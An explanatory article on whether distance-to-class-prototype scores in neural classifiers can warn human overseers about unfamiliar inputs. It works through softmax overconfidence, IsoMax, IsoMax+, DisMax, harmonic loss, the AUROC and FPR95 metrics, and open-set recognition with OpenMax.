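# Can distance-to-prototype outputs tell overseers when a model is out of its depth?

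## What does it mean for a model to be out of its depth, and how is a warning signal scored?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes learned from labeled examples. In use, it also assigns these classes to inputs that belong to none of them or that look quite unlike the training examples. Researchers have therefore looked for a number that could accompany each output and warn an overseer, a person who answers for the system's decisions and can take over a case. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list triggering human oversight as one use of such warnings, even for today's very large models.

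That number can be the distance to a prototype, a point that some networks keep as the center of each class. The farther an input lands from every prototype, the less familiar it presumably is, though most of the difficulty lies in inferring unfamiliarity from distance.

### A cat-or-dog classifier and an airplane

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained to tell cats from dogs and is then given a photograph of an airplane. The network has only two outputs, so it labels every picture "cat" or "dog".

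The computation runs in stages. The network's layers first reduce the photograph to a feature vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the image just before the output layer. The output layer turns this list into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax rule then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

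where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Say the airplane gets a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Since $e^1$ is about 2.7 and $e^4$ about 54.6, the probability of "dog" is 54.6/57.3, or about 95%.

That 95% reflects only the difference between the cat and dog logits, not how strong the evidence for either was. Subtracting 10 from both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The exponential in the softmax also exaggerates modest differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave the digit it predicted an average probability of 91%.

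Class centers keep some of the information that the softmax discards. Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but suppose there are only two, with the cat center at (0, 0) and the dog center at (6, 0). A typical dog photograph lands at (6, 1), a distance of 1 from the dog center. If the airplane lands at (9, 4), it is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ away from the dog center and nearly 10 from the cat center. "Dog" is still the nearest class, but the airplane's distance of 5, its minimum distance score, is five times that of a typical dog. The network can learn the centers during training, or a designer can compute them afterwards by averaging the feature vectors of the training images in each class. The airplane is not guaranteed to land far from both centers because, as Li and colleagues warn, it may share the features that the network uses to separate dogs from cats.

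### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong

"Out of its depth" can mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the model is uncertain, or that the answer is wrong. These often occur together, but each also occurs alone.

An overexposed photograph of a cat may look unlike anything in the training set, yet a network may still correctly label it "cat" with full confidence. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a mild setting and 37.9% at the harshest. More than a third of the labels were still correct at the harshest setting, so an alarm on every brightened picture would reject correct answers.

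A network can be unsure about an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a cat and a dog asleep on the same sofa. If the official label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" 55%, its answer is correct and its doubt is reasonable. ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes, has many images with more than one plausible label. Li and colleagues found that networks were markedly less certain about these than about other familiar images. Scores that use uncertainty as a measure of unfamiliarity were not much better than guessing at separating such images from pictures of new classes.

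Models also make confident mistakes on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that when their classifiers mislabeled ordinary test images, the top probability averaged 80% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for handwritten digits. The network in the brightness experiment mislabeled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, which are the most familiar inputs it could receive.

The distinction matters in practice because each problem has its own best score, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. For picking out unfamiliar inputs, the best score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how likely the input $x$ is under the unfamiliar source divided by how likely it is under the familiar one. This ratio does not use the classifier's answer. For withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, the best score is the expected loss at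 $x$, which is the sum $A(x) + E(x)$. Aleatoric uncertainty, $A$, is the loss that no predictor could avoid (the sofa picture). Epistemic uncertainty, $E$, is the excess over the loss of the best possible predictor, which more training data could shrink. The team compared fourteen uncertainty methods on datasets with many human labels per item, which let them estimate both parts. Some methods ranked at the top by one criterion and at the bottom by another.

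Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They simulated the detector by using their knowledge of where each image came from. Across 18 set-ups that mixed in images of new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The errors it missed were mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs cannot catch these remaining errors, since the simulated detector was already perfect.

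One response, used in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), is to accept a prediction only if a familiarity score clears one threshold and a separate confidence score clears another. In the paper's tests, using two scores instead of one helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images looked clearly different from the familiar ones, but very little when they looked similar.

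### New classes and changed appearances

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training or reference data, and in-distribution when it comes from the same source. OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart. A related task, open-set recognition, requires a classifier to label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes that never appeared in training.

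Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as largely the same problem, usually tested in different ways. An open-set test splits one dataset by class. For example, a model might train on six of the ten digits and then be tested with the other four mixed in. An OOD test treats one whole dataset as familiar and other datasets as unfamiliar. For instance, CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles might be the familiar images and photographs of house numbers the unfamiliar ones.

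For the cat-or-dog network, the airplane is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class, so neither available answer is right. A cartoon cat looks different from the training photos, but the right answer is still "cat", which makes it a covariate shift. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, but not $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label.

People disagree about whether a detector should flag the cartoon cat, and the answer seems to depend on the use. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, includes a test in which the ideal system accepts the changed cat and flags only new classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious model might refuse anything that departs from its training data. There is also no natural cutoff. In the brightness experiment, accuracy falls smoothly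 from 93.7% to 37.9%, so somebody has to decide at which setting a photograph stops being familiar.

Many tests also mix the two shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on ImageNet and tested against Places, a collection of scenes. Those pictures differ from ImageNet in both class and general look, so we can't tell from a good result which difference the detector picked up.

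The terms near and far are ambiguous in the same way. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the familiar ones, as a fox does for the cat-or-dog network, while far OOD inputs, such as an airplane, plainly differ from them. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), the near datasets differ from the familiar one only in their classes, while the far datasets also have an obvious change of style. A warning signal can therefore score high on far OOD largely because it responds to style.

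### From a score to an alarm

An unfamiliarity score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold and accepts the rest. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an early and influential detector that applies a threshold to an adjusted softmax probability.

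Suppose five ordinary photographs of cats and dogs and five photographs of other things get the following made-up minimum distance scores. The 5.0 is the airplane's score.

| Photographs | Minimum distance scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.1, 2.4, 3.5, 4.1, 5.0 |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. With five of each, there are 25 pairs. The unfamiliar scores 3.5, 4.1 and 5.0 are each higher than all five familiar scores, which gives 15 pairs. The unfamiliar scores 2.1 and 2.4 are each higher than every familiar score except 3.2, which adds 8. AUROC is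 therefore 23/25, or 0.92. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. With only five familiar photographs, no threshold accepts exactly 95%, so it must be set at 3.2 to accept all five. Two of the five unfamiliar photographs, at 2.1 and 2.4, fall below 3.2 and pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

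An AUROC of 0.92 can therefore go with missing two in five strange pictures, and in this example a single odd familiar photograph causes all the errors. Real results can look similar. When Liang and colleagues tested how well the plain softmax score separated CIFAR-10 images from cropped photographs from another collection, AUROC was 95.3% and FPR95 was 34.7%. ODIN raised AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, but lowered FPR95 by about 30 points, to 4.3%.

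Papers name and define these measures differently, which can confuse readers. Some report the complement of FPR95 as "TNR at 95% TPR", as Yang, Zhou and colleagues note. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector rejects, 60% in the example, and higher is better. The names come from treating familiar inputs as the "positive" class. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) instead treats unfamiliar inputs as positive and reports the share of them caught at a 5% false alarm rate, which is also 60% in the example. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the name FPR95 for the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the ten scores above, a threshold just under 2.1 catches all five unfamiliar photographs and wrongly flags only the familiar one that scored 3.2, so FPR95 by this definition is 20%.

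The choice of which images count as familiar can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the plain softmax score with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, on ImageNet. The softmax score's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The first definition penalizes a detector for flagging familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the comparison depends on whether a detector is meant to catch only unfamiliar images or also wrong answers.

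### What the overseer needs from the signal

AUROC measures how well the signal ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. But inputs arrive one at a time, so someone must set a threshold beforehand. Zhang and Du (2026), who work on the related problem of finding defects in industrial images, point out in *Bounded AUKS* that AUROC skips this step. If the familiar 3.2 in the example were 2.0, AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet only a threshold between 2.0 and 2.1 would separate the two groups. Nobody would know to put it there without seeing the unfamiliar scores.

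An overseer can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of a held-out set of ordinary photographs. About one familiar input in twenty then raises a false alarm, and whether that is tolerable depends on the volume of inputs. The false alarm rate holds only as long as familiar inputs keep resembling the held-out set, and the share of strange inputs the threshold will catch remains unknown until some arrive.

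Ideally, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs should not need examples of them, but some published results relied on such examples. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested on, although they report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar data can fail when new inputs don't resemble the stand-ins. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class, "unfamiliar", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Distance to a center doesn't require unfamiliar examples, because the centers and the threshold can both come from familiar data.

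## How does an output layer built on distances work, and does its confidence fall far from the centers?

An ordinary output layer has a list of weights for each class. It multiplies each entry of the feature vector by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get the class's score, or logit. A distance-based output layer has a center for each class instead, and its class scores depend only on the distances from the feature vector to the centers. Most of the designs below learn their centers in training.

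An input has feature vector $f$, class $k$ has center $c_k$, and $d_k = \lVert f - c_k \rVert$ is the Euclidean distance between them. The four rules below all pick the class with the smallest $d_k$. They differ in how they turn distances into a confidence, and some give high confidence to an input far from every center.

### Four output rules

The simplest rule puts negative squared distances into the softmax:

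$$p_k = \frac{e^{-d_k^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2}}$$

IsoMax, short for isotropy maximization, uses the plain distance. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed it as a direct replacement for the usual output layer:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-s\,d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-s\,d_j}}$$

The factor $s$, which the team calls the entropic scale, is 10 during training and 1 in use. Standard training penalizes a network by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class, and this pushes $p$ toward 1. With $s = 10$, a small gap between distances is enough to bring $p$ close to 1. For example, if there are two classes and the input is closer to the correct center by 0.5, $p$ is 0.993 during training but only 0.62 in use. Lowering $s$ makes the probabilities much flatter without changing the predicted class.

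Harmonic loss uses inverse powers of the distance and has no exponential:

$$p_k = \frac{1/d_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}$$

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, introduced it to make networks easier to interpret and to let them learn from less data, but did not test it on unfamiliar inputs. The exponent $n$ controls how sharply the rule favors the nearest center. They used $n = 1$ in small networks and about 28 in a language model, following a rule of thumb that $n$ should be near the square root of the number of dimensions.

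A radial basis function gives each class a separate score:

$$K_k = \exp\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The length $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Each score lies between 0 and 1, but the scores don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. DUQ, the system in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), uses a version of this rule with a learned matrix for each class.

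### A familiar point and a far one

Suppose two classes have centers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A familiar input lands at (0.9, 0), which is 0.1 from the first center and 1.9 from the second. A strange input lands at (10, 0), at distances of 9 and 11. The table gives the confidence in the first class under each rule, with $s = 1$ for IsoMax and $\sigma = 1$ for the radial function. It also includes a third point, ten times farther out.

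| Output rule | Familiar point (0.9, 0) | Far point (10, 0) | Very far point (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, squared distances | 0.973 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Softmax, plain distances (IsoMax) | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Harmonic, exponent 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Harmonic, exponent 28 | about 1 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| Radial function | 0.995 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Minimum distance, for comparison | 0.1 | 9 | 99 |

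With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits. For squared distances, the gap at the familiar point is 3.61 − 0.01 = 3.6, so the nearer class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3.6})$, or about 0.973. At the far point the gap is 121 − 81 = 40, so the farther class gets a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. For plain distances, the gap is 1.8 at the familiar point and 2 at the far point.

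So both softmax rules assign higher confidence to the far point than to the familiar one, even though the far point is 90 times as far from its nearest center. An overseer who saw only these probabilities would have more reason to worry about the familiar point.

### Squared distances amount to a linear layer

The result for squared distances is less surprising after some algebra. Expanding the square gives

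$$-\lVert f - c_k \rVert^2 = -\lVert f \rVert^2 + 2\,c_k \cdot f - \lVert c_k \rVert^2$$

The term $-\lVert f \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, as the 10 subtracted from both logits did in the cat-or-dog example. What remains is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot f + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot f + b_j}}, \qquad w_k = 2c_k, \quad b_k = -\lVert c_k \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary linear layer with weights $2c_k$ and bias $-\lVert c_k \rVert^2$. In the example, the weights are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and both biases are −1. At (10, 0) the logits are 19 and −21, which still differ by 40. The canceled term was the only one that measured how far the feature vector lies from the origin, regardless of class.

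The equivalence holds for the probabilities, and so for any score computed from them, such as the top probability or the entropy. It doesn't hold for the distances, which are still available before the softmax. In the other direction, a linear layer's biases can usually take any values, while the distance version ties each bias to the length of its center.

Baek and colleagues placed one point at the origin and four around it, each in its own class, and found that harmonic loss could classify the middle point while an ordinary layer could not. Their formula for the ordinary layer leaves out the biases, so this small demonstration can make the two layers seem more different than they are. Without biases, every logit at the origin is 0, and the middle class can never have the highest logit there. A linear layer with biases solves the problem. If the outer points are at (±1, ±1), the squared-distance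 construction gives the middle class a logit of 0 at the origin and each of the others −2.

In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a longer paper with the same main title, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) cite the equivalence as one reason for using plain rather than squared distances in IsoMax. Their other reasons are that squared distances made training less stable and that, even when training succeeded, the networks were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

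They also cite a 2019 result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf about the whole network, not just its last layer. It applies to networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it straight outward, so it eventually stays in one region. Unless the top two logits have equal slopes along that path, the gap between them then grows in proportion to the distance traveled, and the top probability approaches 1.

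This argument applies to inputs of unlimited size. Pixel values have a maximum, so no real photograph lies arbitrarily far out, and we can't use the argument to predict how confident a network will be about an airplane. But it does show that we can't rely on softmax confidence to fall by itself as inputs become more extreme.

### Far from the centers under the other rules

Using plain distances limits how confident the model can be. By the triangle inequality, a point's distances to two centers can't differ by more than the distance between the centers, which is 2 in the example. The logit gap is therefore at most 2, and the probability at most 0.881. Every point on the axis to the right of the first center, (1, 0), reaches this maximum, so (10, 0) and (1000, 0) get the same 0.881 as the center itself. IsoMax's confidence doesn't keep rising with distance as a linear layer's does, but its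 probabilities don't distinguish near points from far ones along this part of the axis.

Harmonic loss depends on the ratio of the distances. At the familiar point, the second center is 19 times as far away as the first, which gives a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. At (10, 0) the ratio is only 11 to 9, which gives 11/20, or 0.55. As a point moves outward, its distances to all the centers become nearly equal, so the probabilities approach an even split, as one would want from a warning signal. That split is 1/2 here and 1/100 with a hundred classes.

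How far out confidence falls depends on the exponent $n$. At a large distance $R$ from the origin, the ratio of the two distances is about $1 + 2/R$, and its $n$th power is about $e^{2n/R}$. With $n = 28$ this is $e^{56/R}$, so confidence stays high until $R$ is on the order of 56. At about $R = 25$ it is still 90%, although the input is about 250 times as far from its nearest center as the familiar point is. A high exponent therefore delays the warning until the input is far from the centers, and under the rule of thumb a network with many dimensions would have a high exponent.

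Baek and colleagues list scale invariance among the advantages of harmonic loss, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) specify in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that this invariance holds when the feature vectors and the centers grow together. If only the feature vector grows, as between (0.9, 0) and (10, 0), Euclidean distances change unevenly and so do the probabilities. This helps detection, because otherwise harmonic confidence couldn't fall along this line either. The invariance also means that harmonic confidence depends on distance relative to the spacing of the centers, so a distance of 9 is hard to interpret without knowing that spacing.

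Even where harmonic confidence falls, it doesn't distinguish uncertainty from unfamiliarity. At the midpoint (0, 0), both distances are 1, and at (0, 1000), both are about 1000. The harmonic rule and the two softmax rules give each class 0.5 at both points. The midpoint is a case of uncertainty, like the cat and dog on one sofa, while the other point is unfamiliar. A reviewer would probably want to handle the two cases differently.

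The radial function distinguishes the midpoint from (0, 1000), because its two scores are both 0.61 at the midpoint and both practically 0 at (0, 1000). The softmax that failed uses the same squared distance, so the difference must come from dividing by the sum of the scores. At (10, 0) the radial scores are about $e^{-40.5}$ and $e^{-60.5}$. Both are negligible, but the first is hundreds of millions of times larger, so dividing by their sum turns it into a probability of almost exactly 1. Dividing radial scores by their sum gives a softmax over squared distances, up to a constant factor.

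A designer who wants a warning about distance therefore has to use a value computed before that division. The simplest choice is the minimum distance score, $\min_k d_k$. It takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes all the distances to choose a class. If every class has the same $\sigma$ and the same way of measuring distance, the highest radial score ranks inputs in the same order, since it is $\exp(-\min_k d_k^2/2\sigma^2)$. The raw distance has a small practical advantage for very distant inputs. With $\sigma = 1$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the radial score to zero somewhere beyond 14 units, so all points farther away get the same score.

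### IsoMax's centers and the minimum distance

The worked example assumes that familiar inputs land near their centers and strange ones land far away. This assumption has to be tested on real networks, and in the first IsoMax results, the feature vectors were not arranged this way.

Macêdo and colleagues trained two standard image networks, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, once with the usual output layer and once with IsoMax. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) or SVHN (house numbers). The unfamiliar images came from other collections, including TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and LSUN (scenes). The team did not train on any unfamiliar images and kept the entropic scale at 10 for every network and dataset.

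Changing the output layer barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet scored 95.4% with the usual layer and 95.2% with IsoMax, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 77.5% with both. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the team used the entropy of the probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 67.8% for the usual top-probability score to 23.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it fell only from 79.4% to 76.6%, although AUROC rose by more than eight points.

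The longer 2020 paper adds a test on text, in which a small recurrent network sorted newsgroup posts by topic. AUROC rose from 85.4% to 90.0% for distinguishing the posts from movie reviews, and from 80.9% to 82.7% for distinguishing them from image descriptions.

These gains don't show that distance works as a warning, since entropy measures uncertainty, not distance. The entropic scale also accounts for part of them. When the team trained DenseNets on house numbers, switching to distances with a scale of 1 improved detection over the usual layer, and training with scales of 3 and then 10 improved it further. Training with a scale of 1 and changing it afterwards did worse, because the scale affects every weight in the network during training.

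In *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, Macêdo and Ludermir (2021) tested the minimum distance directly and introduced a revised layer, IsoMax+. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over three unfamiliar collections (house numbers, TinyImageNet and LSUN) and five training runs. The ResNet has 110 layers.

| Network and familiar images | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, minimum distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, minimum distance |
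|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 65.5 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.8 | 50.1 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 95.2 | 97.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 |

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with IsoMax, the distance to the nearest center did no better than chance, at 50.1%. The entropy computed from the same feature vectors and centers reached 90.8%, so they contained information that the minimum distance did not capture.

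The ResNet scored 83.7% on CIFAR-10, but its FPR95 was 99.9%, worse than the 95% that guessing would give. A small share of familiar images far from every center can require a threshold so loose that almost everything passes, as with the one odd photograph in the earlier ten-score example.

Measurements in the 2020 paper explain the failure. Under IsoMax, unfamiliar images lay about as far from the centers in general as a familiar image lies from its own, so the distance to the nearest center couldn't distinguish them. The other distances could, and entropy reflects them, because a familiar image is close to one center and clearly farther from the rest, while an unfamiliar one is about equally far from all of them.

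The two-center example suggests how training can produce such an arrangement. Suppose a familiar image of the first class lands at (3, 0), beyond its center. Its distances to the two centers are 2 and 4, so the gap is 2, the same as for an image exactly on the first center. The training loss depends only on this gap, so training does not move the image inward. Now suppose an unfamiliar image produces a weak response in the network and lands near the origin at (0, 0.2), which is 1.02 from both centers. The unfamiliar image then appears more familiar than the familiar one when scored by minimum distance, while the probabilities (0.5 against 0.881) rank the two correctly.

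With more than two classes, the loss for a familiar image is usually lowest at the center. But once the loss is close to zero, further training does little to move the image closer to that point.

### Normalization and its cost

IsoMax+ rescales every feature vector and every center to length 1 before measuring distances:

$$\min_k \left\lVert \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert} - \frac{c_k}{\lVert c_k \rVert} \right\rVert$$

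In the example, normalizing corrects the ranking. The familiar image at (3, 0) moves to (1, 0), directly on its center, so its distance becomes 0. The unfamiliar image at (0, 0.2) moves to (0, 1), which is 1.41 from both centers. Macêdo and Ludermir also argued for normalizing because of vector length. Without it, an input with a short feature vector tends to produce high entropy and look unfamiliar whatever it contains. Classes whose centers are close to the origin have the same problem.

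With IsoMax+ as the output layer, the minimum distance became the better score in all four settings in the table. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its result rose from 50.1% to 97.0%. The team's plots show familiar images moving closer to the centers and unfamiliar ones moving away.

Normalization probably accounts for most of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. IsoMax+ also starts the centers at random positions, because the zero vectors that IsoMax starts from have no direction to normalize. During training, it multiplies the distances by a learned number, because two points on a sphere of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart. The multiplier can't affect the ranking after training, but it may well affect what the network learns.

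The repair makes an IsoMax+ distance depend only on angle, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The strange inputs at (10, 0) and (100, 0) now both move to (1, 0) and get a minimum distance of 0, the most familiar value possible.

In IsoMax+, an input counts as far from the centers only if its feature vector points in an unusual direction. A vector that is abnormally long or short but points in a familiar direction is not flagged. Extreme inputs like those Hein and colleagues considered would often fall in this group, because their feature vectors grow longer while the direction stabilizes. Direction was evidently more useful than length on the image collections in these tests, but the geometry doesn't guarantee the same for other networks or data.

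In some settings, IsoMax+ detected unfamiliar images much better than an ordinary layer scored by entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 59.6% to 3.0%. The hardest case was the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 against house numbers fell from 83.4% to 59.0%, so more than half of the unfamiliar images were still accepted as familiar. Accuracy was within about a point of the ordinary layer's or slightly better.

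### Easy and hard test images

Some of the unfamiliar images in these tests may have been easy to detect because they had been shrunk. TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs are larger than CIFAR's, so the team used shrunken copies that came with the code for ODIN, the detector by Liang and colleagues. Shrinking an image can leave regular patterns in the pixels, which vary with the method used. A network might react to those patterns and produce an unusual feature vector whatever the photograph shows.

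The house-number images are already the same size as CIFAR's. IsoMax+ also improved on the ordinary layer with these images, as in the fall from 59.6% to 3.0%, so traces of shrinking can't explain the whole gain, though they could have inflated the results on the other two collections. House numbers are also an easy test, because they are far OOD for a network trained on CIFAR.

Near OOD images are a harder test. In *Distinction Maximization Loss*, Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Both sets contain small photographs of everyday things in the same format. The table shows FPR95 in percent, first for the ordinary softmax layer with its top-probability score, then for IsoMax+ with the minimum distance. The WideResNet is larger than the other two networks.

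| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet | ResNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 → 82.8 | 80.6 → 82.0 | 78.2 → 81.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 81.9 → 28.4 | 79.4 → 56.7 | 73.3 → 33.1 |
| House numbers | 80.2 → 32.9 | 82.9 → 56.4 | 84.2 → 38.2 |

When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the minimum distance gave no improvement in any of the three networks, and more than 80% of those images passed as familiar. The large gains appear only when the unfamiliar images also differ in style or processing. This is a serious limit for an overseer, because a new class that looks much like the known ones is also easy to miss by eye.

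IsoMax+ did somewhat better in the reverse test, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of ranking in which higher is better, by roughly four to five points. The DenseNet, for example, went from 86.2% to 90.4%. Ten familiar classes may leave more empty space than a hundred do between the centers, where new classes can fall, though the experiment doesn't test this.

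The 2022 results also repeat earlier tests, and some came out weaker. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, IsoMax+'s FPR95 against house numbers was 21.8% in 2021 and 32.9% in 2022, with the same network design and training schedule. The ResNet trained on TinyImageNet was also less accurate with IsoMax+ than with the ordinary layer, at 63.7% against 65.6%. That loss exceeds the one percentage point above which Macêdo and Ludermir had counted a drop as real. Macêdo led both studies, so the 2022 results are not an independent replication.

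The main purpose of the 2022 paper was to introduce a further revision, DisMax, short for distinction maximization. It starts from an observation about the centers of the other classes. Even those usually lie closer to a familiar image than to an unfamiliar one. DisMax therefore adds the average distance to all $N$ centers to each class's own distance, where $D_k$ is the normalized distance times the learned multiplier:

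$$z_k = -\left(D_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j\right)$$

The average is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, just as $\lVert f \rVert^2$ did, and doesn't affect DisMax's probabilities. The detection score therefore has to include it separately. That score is the highest logit plus the average logit minus the entropy. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from IsoMax+'s 32.9% to 7.1% against house numbers, and from 28.4% to 13.4% against TinyImageNet.

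A variant that also trains on patchworks of four images had an FPR95 of 1.0% against TinyImageNet but 33.4% against house numbers. Tuning the system on one kind of unfamiliar image could therefore easily make it worse on another.

When the OOD inputs came from CIFAR-10, the average distance didn't help. The top probability worked better than the new score, but its FPR95 was still 80.0% for plain DisMax and 77.9% for the patchwork variant. Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that near and far OOD inputs need different scores, and in practice nobody knows in advance which kind will arrive.

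On larger images, the new score did better than the top probability for both kinds. The largest test used a ResNet trained on ImageNet and a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs called ImageNet-O. Replacing the ordinary layer with DisMax raised AUROC from 52.4% to 75.8% and lowered FPR95 from 98.8% to 80.9%, with almost the same accuracy.

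## What have prototype classifiers achieved on classes they never saw?

IsoMax+ did worst when the unfamiliar images were new classes in a familiar format. Researchers in open-set recognition study this case, and have trained networks around class centers since about 2018. They did so partly for a theoretical reason, which is that a classifier shouldn't assign inputs far from its training data to a known class.

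### Open space risk and OpenMax

Scheirer and colleagues, who formalized open-set recognition in 2013, gave the name open space to the regions far from any training example. Their open space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies there:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns $x$ to the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the task in *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition* as lowering this risk together with the empirical risk, which is the error on known classes.

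An ordinary output layer has a high open space risk. In the cat-or-dog example, with centers at (0, 0) and (6, 0), a linear layer can split the plane halfway between the centers and label everything to the left "cat" and everything to the right "dog", however far away. The risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. Rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability removes only a strip along the dividing line. A rule that accepts only points within 2 of a center limits each class to a disc, which doesn't grow with the ball.

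Bendale and Boult made a similar objection in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). They found that a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat but doesn't satisfy the formal definition of open-set recognition. Their alternative, OpenMax, keeps the trained network and replaces the softmax. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples and fits a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. For a new input, the curve gives the probability that the input's distance from the class average is abnormal. OpenMax subtracts that fraction of the class's logit and adds it to an extra class, "unknown".

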